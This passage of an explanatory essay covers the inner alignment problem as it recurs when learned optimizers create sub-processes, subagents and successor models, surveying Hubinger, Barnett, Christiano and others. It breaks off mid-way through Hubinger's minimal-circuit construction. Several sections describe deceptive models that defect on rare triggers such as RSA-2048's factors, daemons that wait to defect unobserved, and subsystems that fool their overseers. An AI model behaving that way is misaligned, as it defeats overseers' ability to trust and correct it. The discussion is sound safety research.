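# The inner alignment problem that learned optimizers face with the sub-processes and successors they create

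## What learned optimizers are and how they can create further optimizers

Developers of neural networks choose a measure of performance and a training procedure instead of programming the behaviour they want directly. The procedure adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until the network scores well. The resulting network may work by rules of thumb or by search, in which it generates possible actions or plans, ranks them by some criterion and acts on the best. A network that searches in this way is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. The inner alignment problem is the difficulty of getting its criterion to agree with the measure used to train it.

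A learned optimizer could itself create an optimizer, which might be a search process inside its own computation, a program or agent that it runs, or a new model that it trains. It would then need some assurance that the new optimizer pursues its objective, the same kind of assurance that its developers lacked about it. Whether its problem resembles theirs depends a good deal on which kind of optimizer it creates.

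### Base optimizers, learned optimizers and their objectives

Most of the vocabulary goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who introduced it in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, policies, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if the system represents that function explicitly. Training itself fits this description. Gradient descent, the usual method, works out how a small change to each weight would change the network's error and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. It is the base optimizer, and the error or reward that it works on is the base objective. If the model that comes out of training also fits the description, the model is a learned optimizer, and the criterion by which it ranks its own options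 is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" serves here as the opposite of "meta": one level below instead of one level above.)

The definition depends on what happens inside a system rather than on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Hubinger explained the reason for this choice on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. A model that searches and a model that runs heuristics can behave identically throughout training and still act differently once the situation changes, so behaviour in training can't show which kind a model is. The definition is hard to apply, however. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the field had no general and precise account of what an optimizer is, and that it was hard to tell whether a given model was one because neural networks were difficult to interpret.

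Training need not produce an optimizer at all. A few simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game has no use for search. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay in varied environments, and they sketch why with a small model. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and suppose training can spend $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training can spend $f(x)$ of these bits on giving the network the ability to search with power $x$ in whatever situation it meets, and it spreads the rest over the $N$ situations as ready-made rules. Each situation then receives

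$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

One more bit of search ability is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than $N$ bits from training. That is a poor trade when there are two situations, but probably a very good one when there are a million. The model relies on assumptions that its authors call questionable, such as that the number of bits a search ability takes does not depend on $N$. It therefore gives a reason to expect training to favour learned search to some degree, but does not estimate how strongly.

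### Inner and outer alignment

A learned optimizer's goal can differ from what its developers want in two ways. The outer alignment problem is the gap between the developers' intentions and the base objective, and it arises when they specify the wrong base objective. The inner alignment problem is the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and it can arise even when the base objective is perfect, because nobody specifies the mesa-objective.

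The same group set out the reason formally in a version for the AI Alignment Forum, where evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) published it as *The Inner Alignment Problem* ("evhub" is Hubinger's user name). Assume that the learned optimizer always finds the best policy by its own lights. Then training chooses the weights $\theta^*$ as follows:

$$\theta^* = \operatorname{argmax}_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right), \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \operatorname{argmax}_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right).$$

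The base objective scores only the policy $\pi_\theta$, meaning the model's behaviour. The mesa-objective affects training only through this behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training get the same score. In the group's example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. A model whose mesa-objective is light and one whose mesa-objective is button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The delay provides evidence that the reward comes from the lamp, but selection on behaviour doesn't use it.

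A learned optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as old ones. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The trained agent then faces a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it heads for a blue door, it has generalized as its developers hoped. If it navigates competently to the red objects, it was pseudo-aligned all along. This failure is more worrying than getting lost, because the agent's skill at mazes has carried over but its agreement with the base objective has not.

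The standard analogy is evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection is a base optimizer whose objective is inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives. Plants follow heuristics that selection has fixed in advance, whereas humans plan, and they plan for food, company, sex, comfort and much else, but rarely for the spread of their genes. Among early humans, these aims went together with reproduction and were far easier to pursue than reproduction itself. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of having offspring twenty years later. In circumstances that were absent during human evolution, the same aims can lead people away from reproduction, as when they decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to hold up under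 intense scrutiny. They note, for example, that evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. The analogy still shows that an optimization process can produce an optimizer with different aims. Humans have also built optimizers of their own, so they correspond to a learned optimizer that creates another.

### From one level to two

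Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole network that runs a search, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network. Anything that this network creates therefore needs its own name. A sub-optimizer is an optimizer that a learned optimizer creates within its own computation, or as a program or agent that it runs. A successor is a separate model that an AI system designs, trains or modifies. Second-level alignment is agreement between the learned optimizer's objective and that of any optimizer it creates.

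Second-level alignment does not imply alignment with the developers' goals. If the maze agent seeks red things and builds a helper that also seeks them, the two are perfectly aligned with each other, but neither does what the developers intended.

Optimizers also differ in whether anyone meant to create them. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term meta-optimizer for a system whose task is to produce optimizers, and use mesa-optimization for cases where search emerges in a model only because it helped with some other task. (Earlier writing called an unintended optimizer a daemon.) They generally think of the base optimizer as a plain algorithm, not as an intelligent agent that chooses to make a subagent, though some of their considerations also apply to such an agent. Unlike gradient descent, a capable model might understand what it is producing, and this is the most obvious point where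 the parallel between developers and model could fail. The importance of this difference varies among the three ways a model could create an optimizer.

### A procedure inside the model's own activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. Language models can still pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the weights store a general procedure from training, the activations hold what the model has extracted from the current prompt, and it is an open question when this amounts to running a learning algorithm.

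In small networks, at least, it sometimes does. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained transformers (the network design behind most language models) to predict the next element of synthetic sequences that simple dynamical systems had generated. Nothing in the training task mentioned learning. They first proved that a single simplified attention layer, the component that lets each position in a sequence draw on earlier ones, can with suitable weights carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on

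$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

where the $s$ are the elements seen so far and $\Phi$ is a matrix that predicts each element from the one before. They then looked for the same mechanism in networks that ordinary training had produced. The early layers had learned to bind neighbouring elements together, which the construction requires, and the authors conclude that later layers use these pairs for gradient-based learning. They limit the conclusion to the settings they studied.

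That is an optimizer that arose as a by-product, and no one specified its objective (the squared error above). It is still only one level down from training, because the inner procedure adjusts a matrix, which cannot search for anything. The problem would recur only if the inner search ranged over candidates rich enough to be optimizers themselves, or if a model that already plans started a subsidiary search with a different criterion. In-context learning also does not always involve search. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits of a two-layer transformer that had learned to predict random sequences from a set of sources, in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. When the set was small, the network identified the source from the context and recalled its statistics from memory. When the set was large, it matched the current element to earlier occurrences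 and pooled what had followed them. As they describe them, neither circuit proposes candidates and scores them.

Whether current language models contain internal search in the strict sense is still an open empirical question. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) write in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the extent of implicit planning in such models is unknown. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) write in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that it is also unknown how much the models consider alternative continuations without outside scaffolding.

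If a sub-optimizer did arise here, its objective would come from whatever made it useful to the process that produced it, and might be one that neither the model nor the developers intended. Developers can record every activation, but inferring objectives from those records is an unsolved problem. The model may not be able to observe its own activations. It can describe its processing, but that description is just another output, and its accuracy has to be checked against separate evidence.

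### Programs and agents that the model runs

A model can also create an optimizer whose objective is written explicitly in code. For example, a model asked to plan a delivery route might write a program that tries many routes and keeps the shortest. The program is clearly an optimizer, and both the model and a human reviewer can read its objective in the source code. The objective may still be a poor one (perhaps the shortest route ignores opening hours), but that is an outer alignment problem, because the program pursues the objective as written.

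Claude Code, a programming tool that the AI company Anthropic builds on its Claude models, lets Claude write a script that starts other agents and gives them instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of subagents running in parallel in a session. According to Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), the script can also determine which model each agent runs on and whether it works in an isolated copy of the files. The same post describes a tournament in which several agents attempt the same task by different approaches, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one is left. This workflow as a whole comes close to the definition of an optimizer because it generates candidates and selects among them by a stated criterion, even if no single model in it searches internally.

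Claude creates subagents deliberately, either because a user asks for a workflow or because the user has turned on a setting that lets Claude decide when a task warrants one. A subagent's objective comes from both Claude's prompt, which sets the task, and the dispositions the subagent acquired in training. Careful instructions cannot remove a flaw in the subagent's weights, and if Claude and the subagent are the same model, they are likely to share that flaw.

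Anthropic's documentation says that the user can read the script before it runs and can afterwards open each agent's prompt, recent tool calls and result. Claude sees less by default, because intermediate results stay in the script's variables and only the final answer enters its context. The software also tracks where an instruction came from. In the mode where a classifier approves actions without asking the user, a prompt that the script passes to a subagent does not count as a request from the user. These measures cover what agents read, write and do, so a transcript can show that a subagent followed its instructions on one occasion but not what it would do on another. Developers face the same limit when they test a model.

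### Successors that the model trains or modifies

In the remaining case, the model builds another model. It either writes the training code, chooses or generates the data, and defines the reward, or it alters the weights of an existing system. Models already do parts of this work under human direction.

Here the creator takes over the developers' role almost exactly. It chooses the base objective, but the successor's mesa-objective results from gradient descent's search. The creator therefore faces both gaps. It may fail to express its own objective as a reward, and even with a faultless reward, the successor may still learn an objective based on the redness of the doors. Changing the weights directly would avoid this only if the creator understood what the weights do.

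Hubinger and colleagues considered such a chain in connection with Comprehensive AI Services, K. Eric Drexler's model of AI development in which services develop further services and humans take part at each layer. A service in the middle of the chain would be a meta-optimizer for the service below it, because its task is to produce that service. It could also be a mesa-optimizer relative to the service above it, with an objective that the service above did not specify.

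The creator and the developers can both, in principle, inspect the successor's code, data, reward, finished weights and behaviour under test, though the creator may work through far more of this material than people can. The developers must also find out why the creator chose that data and reward, and the files do not contain that information.

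## The informal argument that the alignment problem repeats one level down

The idea that a learned optimizer could face the same problem as its developers is older than the term "mesa-optimizer". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, described it in 2015 in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*. He started from an analogy with evolution, arguing that human aims diverged from reproduction when brains began to create and share ideas and their abilities grew rapidly. He worried that an advanced AI might similarly optimize one of its own components so heavily that the component became an optimizer with a different aim and took over the whole system.

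Writers on the subject seldom set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. A learned optimizer will sometimes create another optimizer, deliberately or by accident.
2. The new optimizer's objective may differ from its creator's.
3. The creator cannot reliably detect the difference and remove it.
4. The new optimizer has enough influence for the difference to matter.

If all four premises are true, aligning a model does not by itself align everything the model creates. This informal argument can show that such a failure is possible and what it depends on, but not how often it would happen. Some premises are also much more secure than others.

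### Whether a learned optimizer would create another

Peter Barnett's *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* numbers the levels at which alignment can fail. Level 0 is outer alignment, Level 1 is inner alignment and Level 2 is second-level alignment. Humans are the learned optimizers in his version of the evolutionary analogy. A factory owner who wants food, happiness and status might build an AI to maximize paperclips, which would be a Level 2 failure. If that AI then developed an inner optimizer that aimed at something other than paperclips, that would also be a Level 3 failure.

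Barnett doubted that a model would create an optimizer during a single pass through its network. The model would need to run something like a virtual machine inside its own activations, and a model capable of that would probably have better ways to reach its goal. He thought people were more likely to give a model resources that last beyond one pass, such as the ability to write and run programs. Developers have since given models this ability, for instance in Claude Code. The premise is therefore clearly true of programs and agents, but much less certain for processes inside a network.

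Some of the safety conditions that Yudkowsky lists on Arbital would make the premise false. He wanted at least one condition on the list to hold wherever an AI applies optimization pressure. One is that the pressure is knowably and reliably too weak to produce a daemon. He thought that every system of the time was probably weak enough, though nobody could claim to know it. It is harder to think so of current systems now that small transformers have been found to run gradient descent of their own, even if they only use it to fit a matrix. Another condition is that the thing being optimized is too restricted to contain an optimizer, however hard the search. Yudkowsky's example was a three-layer network without feedback loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons. This restriction may work for a narrow component, but it would rule out searching over computer programs or the weights of large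 models, where a capable system has most to gain.

A further condition is that the AI understands the problem of daemons well enough to avoid creating any reasoning mechanism outside itself. A rule against one type of daemon would not be enough, because a strong search may find the most similar type that the rule does not cover. The remaining condition allows the AI to create new optimizers, but only subagents that share all of its goals and safety properties. If the AI has little impact on the world, avoids optimizing too hard, keeps to its current task and stops when someone presses a shutdown button, its subagents must do the same, and the same button must stop them.

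There are also reasons to doubt the premise, at least for internal processes. In a footnote to *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who thinks Yudkowsky far too pessimistic, asks whether a person's visual cortex could become "deceptively aligned" to the objective of modelling the visual field, so that it modelled the scene only as a means to some hidden end. The suggestion sounds absurd, and the brain has many subsystems that learn without turning into rivals. Pope adds that an inner optimizer would have few ways to influence its own training. He also distrusts the word "optimizer". One can probably redescribe any network's computation as a search for the minimum of some energy function without changing what the network does. If so, we learn nothing about its behaviour by calling it a search.

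Pope reports mixed evidence on a related worry. John Wentworth had described "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that exploit flaws in a search process to persist. A forum user called DaemonicSigil then constructed a very artificial 16-dimensional problem in which gradient descent produced one. When Ulisse Mini raised the number of dimensions to 1,000, the results were very different and weakly suggested that extra dimensions make such patterns rarer. Even 1,000 dimensions is tiny compared with a real network, and Pope says people drew different conclusions from the exercise.

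The visual cortex is a good reason to doubt that every useful sub-process becomes a rival, but it is a weaker guide to agents and successors. The cortex models what reaches the eyes and has little influence over it, whereas an agent with tools acts on the world and can affect what it encounters next. The brain's planning parts also did not create the visual cortex. Readers of *It Can't Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down* made a similar point about the body's cells, which sometimes compete with one another against the body's interests. Evolution shaped both the cells and the person through the same genes, so the cells are not optimizers that the person created. Neither example shows what happens when a planning system sets out to build another.

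### Why the new objective could differ

The most careful account of why a system's parts end up with different aims is *Subsystem Alignment* by abramdemski (Abram Demski's user name) and Garrabrant (2018), part of a series on agents that belong to the world they reason about. They consider an agent that builds houses and needs a subsystem for the stairs. If the subsystem has the whole goal of building a good house, it is a second house-builder and the task is no simpler. If its only goal is good stairs, it may sacrifice the rest of the house to them. The agent needs a subsystem that aims to build stairs that serve the house as a whole. The subsystem must also actually build good stairs, not merely convince the rest of the agent that it has.

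They thought this might not be so hard where the agent sets up a subgoal explicitly. But eventually the agent will have divided the problem as far as it knows how and will have to search through possible solutions. An optimizer that this search finds must do well in the cases the search examines. It must also make the problem easier, because running the same search again inside it would be pointless. So its objective will tend to be a convenient substitute for the real one. For example, a search for something that makes pizza might find an optimizer that likes kneading dough.

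This can happen even when the creator has the right objective. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger discusses meta-learning as one of the "hard cases" for a proposed method of catching models that behave badly on rare inputs. Suppose a model has learned to run its own learning procedure, which looks for a policy that scores well on the data it has, judged by the objective its developers intended. Even if the developers have a strong guarantee that the model will not deceive them, they lack that guarantee for the policy its learning procedure finds. Hubinger describes the task as "forwarding" the safety guarantee from the training process to the learning process inside the model, and his counterexample about minimal circuits is a theoretical instance of how this could fail. Even with the right values, the model selects policies by their performance, as gradient descent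 did, and this does not determine why a policy performs well.

Barnett illustrates the two levels with a maze, and his example becomes clearer with some numbers. In training, the exit is always at position (10, 10). The base objective is to reach the exit, but the model learns to head for (10, 10). While it runs, the model creates a route-finding algorithm, and this algorithm tries to get as far from the origin as possible. If the exit is at $(a, b)$ and the agent at $(x, y)$, and if we ignore the walls and count only horizontal and vertical steps, the three objectives are

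$$\min\; |x-a|+|y-b|, \qquad \min\; |x-10|+|y-10|, \qquad \max\; x+y.$$

On a grid that runs from 0 to 10 in each direction, all three lead to the same corner. A second grid runs from 0 to 20, with the exit at (15, 3).

| Objective | End point on the 0–10 grid | End point on the 0–20 grid | Steps from the exit on the 0–20 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | (10, 10) | (15, 3) | 0 |
| Reach (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 5 + 7 = 12 |
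| Get far from the origin | (10, 10) | (20, 20) | 5 + 17 = 22 |

The algorithm also ends up 20 steps from its creator's target. If the model had tested it only on small grids, the tests would have shown no sign of the problem.

Barnett compares the chain to the game of telephone, in which a message gets a little more garbled with each person who passes it on. He expects the objective at each level to be less correlated with the base objective than the one before. That is reasonable but not always true, because two errors can partly cancel out, though this can't be relied on. For example, with the exit at (18, 18), the model that seeks (10, 10) stops 16 steps short, while the algorithm that moves away from the origin gets within 4 steps.

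The example has another weakness as an analogy. A model that wants to reach (10, 10) and writes its own route-finder can put (10, 10) into the code. If it writes "far from the origin" instead, it has specified the wrong goal, and anyone who reads the program can see the mistake. The factory owner made the same kind of mistake by asking for paperclips and got a machine that makes them, which Barnett himself labels "outer-misaligned". His Level 2 therefore covers two different failures: a creator can state its goal badly, or a search can find something with a goal nobody stated. The second repeats the inner alignment problem more directly, and it requires the creator to search for or train its optimizer instead of writing it.

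His example of a language model comes closer. As a model is trained to classify research papers, part of it becomes an optimizer that writes summaries. The optimizer creates another model to describe equations and trains that model using its own ratings of the descriptions. The equation model may then learn to produce descriptions that are false but highly believable to the optimizer. Barnett thinks the scenario requires the language model to have some control over its own training, for example because its outputs become training data.

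### How the risk adds up over several levels

As a simple model, suppose that each level preserves the objective of the level above with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $n$ levels all preserve it with probability $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.95, ten levels all preserve it with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. For ten levels to preserve it with probability 0.95, $p$ would have to be about 0.995. When a creator trains its successor, $p$ is the probability of avoiding both of the failures just described.

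But the assumption of independence is doubtful. All the optimizers in a chain may depend on one method of passing on objectives, or may even be copies of one model with the same flaws. In the extreme case, the method either works at every level or fails at every level. If it works with probability 0.95, the whole chain is sound with probability 0.95, however long it is. Success rates may also change from level to level. If the chance of failure starts at 5% and halves with each level because each creator is better at passing on its objective than the last, even an endless chain stays intact with probability of about 0.90. If each new optimizer is harder to understand than the one before, success rates fall instead, and $p^n$ is too optimistic. The formula also leaves out repair. Developers who can inspect a chain and replace a bad link have better odds than it gives.

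It is also hard to know what $p$ is. Hubinger works through the simplest case, in which a system fails at random with some fixed but unknown probability. If every success rate seems equally likely beforehand, and the system then passes $t$ tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in $d$ later uses is

$$\frac{d}{t+d+1}.$$

After 1,000 clean tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten uses and about 50% over a thousand. This estimate holds only if the later uses are just like the tests, and a deceptive system would look for differences between them. For example, it might behave well until it reads the factors of RSA-2048, a large number published as a factoring challenge that no one has yet solved. A tester can't construct that input, but the system may well come across it one day.

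### Whether the creator is better placed than the developers

The parallel between developers and model is weakest here, because a capable model, unlike gradient descent, would know that it was creating an optimizer. Barnett accepts that it would have a strong incentive not to create a powerful optimizer with different goals. It might even monitor its own computation for such optimizers. It may also know its own objective better than developers know what people value, and it might be able to copy that objective directly instead of approximating it with a reward. However, it may be unable to find its objective in its own weights or describe it correctly.

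*Doom doubts* uses this point to argue for optimism. It treats inner alignment as a version of the old problem of delegation, which people have dealt with since the first tribes. Humans and an AI would agree that agents must not pursue their own subgoals. The AI would have many agents, each with a fraction of its power, so it would have plenty of resources left to monitor them. *Doom doubts* also argues that an AI that couldn't control its agents would never become superintelligent, because its plans would keep going wrong.

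Readers raised several objections. An AI might solve the problem for itself and still refuse to serve human goals, which would leave it with obedient agents and humans worse off. Current networks also don't contain a powerful overseer and many weak agents; someone would have to design a system that way. Even copies of an AI might diverge over time, or form organizations with incentives that none of the copies has. A reader of *Subsystem Alignment* suggested that companies might offer useful lessons, since shareholders have to align managers, who have to align their own subordinates. David Manheim replied that the theory of such relationships assumes that the goal can be turned into a good metric, and that such a metric is missing here.

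Barnett argues that the danger lies at middling competence. A weak model can't create another optimizer, so nothing can go wrong at Level 2. A very strong one can create optimizers that share its objective. In between, there may be a range where a model can build an optimizer but can't align it and doesn't realize that building it is a bad idea. A model that gets more competent during training could pass through this range. Barnett compares it to people who invent a dangerous technology before they are wise enough to control it.

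This is plausible, but the upper end of the range is less secure than he suggests. How hard it is to align an optimizer depends on the optimizer as well as on its creator. A model that can reliably control a route-finder may be out of its depth with a successor more capable than itself, and stronger creators can build stronger successors. If the difficulty rises as fast as the skill, the middling range never ends. (A model that saw this coming might decline to build such a successor at all.)

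Testing alone would not get a creator out of this range either. abramdemski and Garrabrant consider a program that should only ever print 1, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some faulty programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0. As programs get longer, the longest possible delay grows faster than any computable function, so in the worst case no feasible amount of testing is enough. That limit applies to both people and models. A model would have an advantage only if it could understand the inner workings of what it has built better than people can.

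More competence can also expose a flaw that was there from the start. Hubinger and colleagues call a model suboptimality aligned if it has the wrong objective but behaves well because of some defect in its reasoning. They imagine a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and cleans well as long as it believes that the dirt it removes stops existing. Suppose that this robot builds a better-informed helper and passes on its objective perfectly. The helper knows that cleaning only moves dirt from one place to another, so it has reason to look for a way to destroy matter instead. The helper is fully aligned with the robot but doesn't do the cleaning the developers wanted.

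### Whether the difference would matter

A subsystem with a slightly wrong goal is not much of a threat if its actions are limited enough. In the comments on *Subsystem Alignment*, Rohin Shah objected that the post seemed to assume subagents with long-term goals. When he writes a post, he aims to write a good one without asking how each sentence serves his larger goals, yet he doesn't polish it forever. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a short list of permitted actions or a restriction to ordinary methods. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that engineers routinely handle small mismatches of this kind by limiting what a component's output can affect. One model he worked on only chose which items to show a user, and even a superhuman intelligence in its place could not do much harm through those choices.

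Manheim answered that a subsystem can't do the right thing, however capable it is, if nobody has been able to tell it the whole goal. He is right that limits on output don't make the goal correct, but they do limit the damage, which may be enough for many useful components. An agent with access to files and the internet could do much more damage, as could a successor meant to replace its creator. A narrow channel also offers less protection when the system comes to depend on what passes through it. In one version of Barnett's equation story, the describer gives accurate answers until the summarizer depends on them, and only then uses its answers to steer the summarizer.

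The outcome ultimately depends on the balance of power between the parts. abramdemski and Garrabrant advise against any design that works only as long as an agent can outsmart its subsystems, unless there is a strong reason to think it always can. In their example, one subsystem forms beliefs and another acts on them, and the second becomes capable enough to fool the first into reporting success. Garrabrant said in the comments that he found such neat power struggles unrealistic and expected real failures to go in a more random direction.

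*It Can’t Be Mesa-Optimizers All The Way Down* argues that the regress is somewhat reassuring. A sub-optimizer that defeats its creator takes control, but its own sub-optimizers can then defeat it. Either the sequence reaches an optimizer that can reliably prevent this, or no goal stays in control for long. The first possibility would mean that optimizers can be built that don't produce successful rivals, but not that people could find out how in time. The paper also concedes that its argument may only restate the point that AIs will have to solve alignment too.

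### Avoiding learned optimization or making alignment hereditary

Barnett concluded that developers should try to avoid learned optimizers altogether. The alternatives he considered were to align a learned optimizer and also stop it from creating others, or to allow any number of levels and require each to be robustly aligned with the one above. Both seemed very difficult to him because they depend on predicting what a moderately competent model will do, when such a model can make mistakes.

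Several readers thought that his preferred option did not really exist. One argued that someone will build models that can search and plan, whatever more cautious people decide, because such models will be more powerful and useful than those that can't. Another said that learned optimization is unavoidable because general intelligence requires both learning and planning. Judging by a reply in the same discussion, Barnett himself thought it fairly likely that AI systems could surpass humans in many important areas without performing optimization as part of their computation.

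One reader proposed making alignment "hereditary" instead. A model would have a technique for creating new optimizers that aligns them with the base objective and teaches them the same technique. This has the form of a proof by induction. If the first model is aligned and has the technique, the second will be aligned and have it too, and so on down the chain. The proposal also avoids errors that build up from copy to copy, since every optimizer gets its objective from the original rather than from the previous copy. Arbital's condition that subagents share all of the original's goals and safety properties is very similar.

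If the chain is long, each step from one level to the next has to work almost perfectly, which is difficult. Safety properties may be even harder to pass on than goals. For example, suppose an AI is built to pick at random from the best 1% of a set of ordinary actions, so that it never optimizes too hard. Its selection rule would still let it write a program that optimizes without that limit, if doing so were one of those actions. A reply to the hereditary proposal made the same point as Hubinger's meta-learning case, that a model with the right objective may still have a faulty optimization process and create a misaligned optimizer by mistake, most likely midway through training. The reply added that the field lacks good definitions of optimization and agency. A response to it conceded that hereditary alignment is hard but argued that avoiding all learned optimization is not obviously easier.

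Barnett later abandoned his position. In a 2023 note, he called the post "pretty confused and confusing" and wrote that avoiding mesa-optimizers no longer seemed a coherent aim, because it sounded like never building powerful AI. He did not regret writing the post, and he thought it had come close to an important problem, robust delegation, the problem of how an agent can hand its goals to helpers and successors and have good reason to trust them.

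## Theoretical results on keeping internal sub-processes aligned

To pass its goals on reliably, a model needs some assurance that no rival optimizer, or daemon, has formed among its sub-processes. Theorists have studied this problem in two idealized settings, where exact statements are possible. In the first, training always finds the smallest program that does a job, and the question is whether that program could contain a daemon. In the second, an agent reasons almost perfectly, and the question is whether an optimizer inside it could still steer it. Work on both began with optimistic arguments, which ran into difficulty in cases where a system has to search for or train a part of itself.

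### Why the smallest circuit might contain no daemon

In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts with a simple prediction method that searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it from then on. The search might find a daemon, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their consequences. The daemon might predict well because it has worked out that only good predictors survive the search. Under different conditions, it may lose that reason and start giving "predictions" that serve its own ends.

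Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones, regardless of how long they take to run. He attributed the problem to "too much compute", since a short program can start a computation large enough to contain intelligent agents. He suspected that the problem would disappear if the search selected only for computational efficiency.

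To make this more precise, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A Boolean circuit is an arrangement of simple logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates.

Intuitively, the smallest circuit that solves a problem can't contain a daemon, because a daemon wastes computation. Suppose that 10,000 gates make the predictions and another 500 work out whether it is worth predicting well. Throughout training, the answer is yes. If we replace the 500 gates with a hardwired "yes", the circuit makes the same predictions with fewer gates and can never arrive at "no", so the original circuit wasn't the smallest. Christiano also argued that any useful work the daemon does is itself a computation inside the circuit, so a smaller circuit should be able to do that work without the daemon around it.

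Turning this into a proof is difficult. Christiano did not expect a clean definition of a daemon, and he said he didn't know what the theorem would say. The parts of a computation can also be tangled together. In the extreme case, cryptography hides the daemon's structure so well that no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works. This doesn't refute the conjecture because, as a reader pointed out, the smaller circuit only has to exist, not be efficient to find. But it does rule out the most natural proof, which would give an efficient procedure for removing the daemon.

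Readers also found some trivial counterexamples, in which scheming is already part of the problem. The smallest circuit that predicts the moves of a deceitful opponent in a game may well contain a model of a deceitful opponent. A circuit that takes any program as input and outputs the first steps of its run will simulate a scheming agent if given one as input. Christiano agreed that the conjecture would have to exclude such cases by assuming that the problem is "generic", although nobody had defined that term.

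Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, raised a more important difficulty. Evolution gave humans aims such as tasty food and friendship as a shortcut to genetic fitness. The smallest circuit that matched humans at spreading their genes in some range of environments would presumably use the same shortcut, because pursuing food and friends directly takes less computation than working out what increases fitness. It would then keep pursuing them in environments where they no longer helped.

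In response, Christiano distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon aims at something that leads to the desired result, as food leads to reproduction. A downstream daemon aims at something the desired result leads to. For example, a daemon that aims to survive predicts well because it reasons that good predictors survive. Only downstream daemons do this extra reasoning, which a smaller circuit could skip, so the argument from waste applies only to them. A preference for small circuits may even encourage upstream daemons.

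Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones. He also thought they were much easier to deal with, because developers can test a model in a wider range of situations and see where its substitute goal diverges from the real one. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to defect without being caught. He noted that pessimists usually describe a daemon that starts upstream and becomes downstream as it grows more capable. Dai added that wider testing may not help much if nobody knows what to do when a model fails, and less careful projects carry on in the meantime.

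### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger replied to Christiano in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He uses "deceptive" for any model that generalizes in a harmful way, whether or not it pretended to be aligned in training. He grants that a model that keeps checking whether training is over spends time on a check that an aligned model skips, so rewarding speed in training could favor aligned models. But he argues that even a strong reward for speed would not solve the inner alignment problem when the fastest way to do a task is to learn the solution on the spot.

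The formal version describes a task as a Markov decision process,

$$T = (X, A, p, P, r),$$

where $X$ is the set of states the world can be in, $A$ the set of actions, $p$ the probability of starting in each state, $P$ the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $r$ the reward. A policy $\pi$ chooses an action in each state, and $V_T(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect on task $T$. The expression $C(\pi, x)$ is true if the policy behaves deceptively in state $x$. A policy counts as deceptive on a task if this is true in at least one of the task's states.

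The argument needs two assumptions. The first is that there is a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$ for which the smallest adequate circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. "Adequate" means that its average reward over the set reaches some threshold $B$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\left[V_T(\pi_{\text{learn}})\right] \ge B.$$

Hubinger's example is a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". Each task includes its own training data, so the circuit must handle new data, and people solve such tasks with machine learning. The second assumption is that the set contains at least one task, $T_{\text{bad}}$, on which the circuit's search finds a deceptive policy.

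So far the circuit is the smallest one for a whole set of tasks, while Christiano asked about the smallest circuit for a single problem. Hubinger therefore merges the set into one large task, $T^*$. Its states are all the states of all the original tasks, kept separate so that no two tasks share one. An episode begins by picking one of the original tasks at random, with equal probability, and then a starting state from that task. Actions and rewards stay as they were, and nothing leads from one task to another. The expected reward on the large task is then simply the average over the original ones:

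$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\, V_T(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\left[V_T(\pi)\right].$$

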